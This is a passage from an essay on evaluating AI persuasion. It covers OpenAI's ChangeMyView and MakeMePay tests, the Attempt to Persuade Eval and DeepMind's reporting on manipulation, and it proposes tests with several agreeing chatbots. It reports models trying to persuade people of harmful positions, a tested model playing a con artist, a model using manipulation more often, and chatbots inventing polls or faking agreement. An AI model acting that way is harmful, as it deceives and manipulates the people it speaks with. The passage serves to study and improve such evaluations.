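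Around the beginning of 2025, OpenAI reported results from the ChangeMyView and MakeMePay tests in several *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. For the ChangeMyView test, it collected replies that people had written on the forum of that name and had its models reply to the same posts. Raters then scored a mix of the human and model replies for persuasiveness. The result was the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. Unlike the University of Zurich researchers, OpenAI did not post the models' replies on the forum.

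Keeping the test off the forum removes the influence of votes, deltas and other members' comments. But as in the vaccination studies, the raters judged the text, and their own opinions may not have changed. A reply might also score well only because it mentions a convincing poll.

In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and a second model plays someone who has just received some money. OpenAI recorded how often the second model paid and how much it gave. Some models might pay without being tricked, so to measure what the con artist's tricks added, an evaluator would also need a version in which the con artist simply asks for money, as many times as it would during a full conversation.

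*Persuade Me if You Can* and most other tests that use a language model as the target don't control for repetition, so what they measure as persuasion may be an effect of repetition.

In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. The first version had covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. The company did not explain which of these conditions persuasion fails to meet.

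OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may prevent some harm, but they do not define a level of persuasive ability at which a model would need safeguards before release. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

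The policy could change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cybersecurity ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

### Willingness and success

The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model is willing to persuade, since a model that refuses to argue for terrorism can't persuade anyone of it, however eloquent it is. Researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of positions ranging from harmless (cake is better than pie) to plainly criminal, and count how often it tries.

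*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in February. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on plainly harmful subjects less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried 35% of the time.

The rates depend on the settings. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did more. The rate also fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one that described the exercise as research and one that urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every level of reasoning.

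No human reads these messages, so social proof cannot inflate the score. The score also doesn't show whether anyone would find the messages convincing, and testing that on such topics would be unethical. Researchers could count how many attempts falsely claim that most people agree, which would show how readily models use the tactic without exposing anyone to it.

Google DeepMind reports both how willing its models are to manipulate people and how well they succeed. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, as quoted by Kowal and colleagues, the model used manipulation more often than earlier models, but the company "did not see evidence" of greater success. The average odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the margins of error were too wide for the increase to be statistically significant.

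Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro really is more persuasive. A doubling is the best single estimate from those data, but the margins are so wide that the data are compatible with anything from no change to much more than a doubling. Google's finding is therefore not evidence that the model is safe in this respect. A larger study would resolve more than further debate about this one, and could also separate the effect of majority claims from that of the other tactics.

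### Groups of agents

Song and colleagues' experiment, which had fewer than 100 participants, is the only one in the table that exposes participants to several AI speakers. A few academic experiments outside the table also do this, such as the one in which three agents gradually changed sides, but none of the company or government evaluations in the table does.

The omission matters because persuasion covers much more than private debate. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) counts mass persuasion and attempts to change what people believe everyone else knows as forms of persuasion. Accounts that work together to fake agreement use this kind of influence. Linch also considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Chen and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out one form of persuasion,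 flooding social media with AI-written content.

Evaluators could fill much of this gap cheaply by adding one condition to an existing study. In a one-to-one trial with 1,000 people per group, another 1,000 people could hear the same arguments from the same chatbot while two other chatbots say only that they agree. With the 25-point standard deviation from the tram example and a good measure of prior opinion, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an added effect of about 1.9 points from the other chatbots' agreement.

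### Whether only the total effect matters

Someone concerned with risk might consider these controls unnecessary. A chatbot can get a voter to change sides by inventing a poll, and the people running an influence campaign will use whatever works. On this view, evaluators should let the AI use every tactic it has and report the total effect.

This is right when the test closely resembles the threat. But a one-to-one trial measures the total effect of one private conversation, which could be much smaller or larger than the total effect of a campaign that also uses fake supporters, votes and shared posts.

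Experiments could overstate the danger because they pay participants for their attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest, given that AI can write almost for free. Tadepalli goes further and argues that the persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. It might be hard to recognise, though, since a shift in opinion on a forum could have many causes.

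Reach can matter more than the size of the effect on each person. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot that moves people by 10 points but reaches only 2% of voters, and a crowd of agreeing accounts that moves readers by 1 point but reaches 40% of voters. Averaged over the electorate, the chatbot's effect is 0.2 points and the crowd's is 0.4, so an evaluator who tested only the chatbot would miss the larger effect.

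A single measure of total persuasive effect can't show how much influence would remain if a platform removed fake accounts or a developer trained its model not to invent polls.
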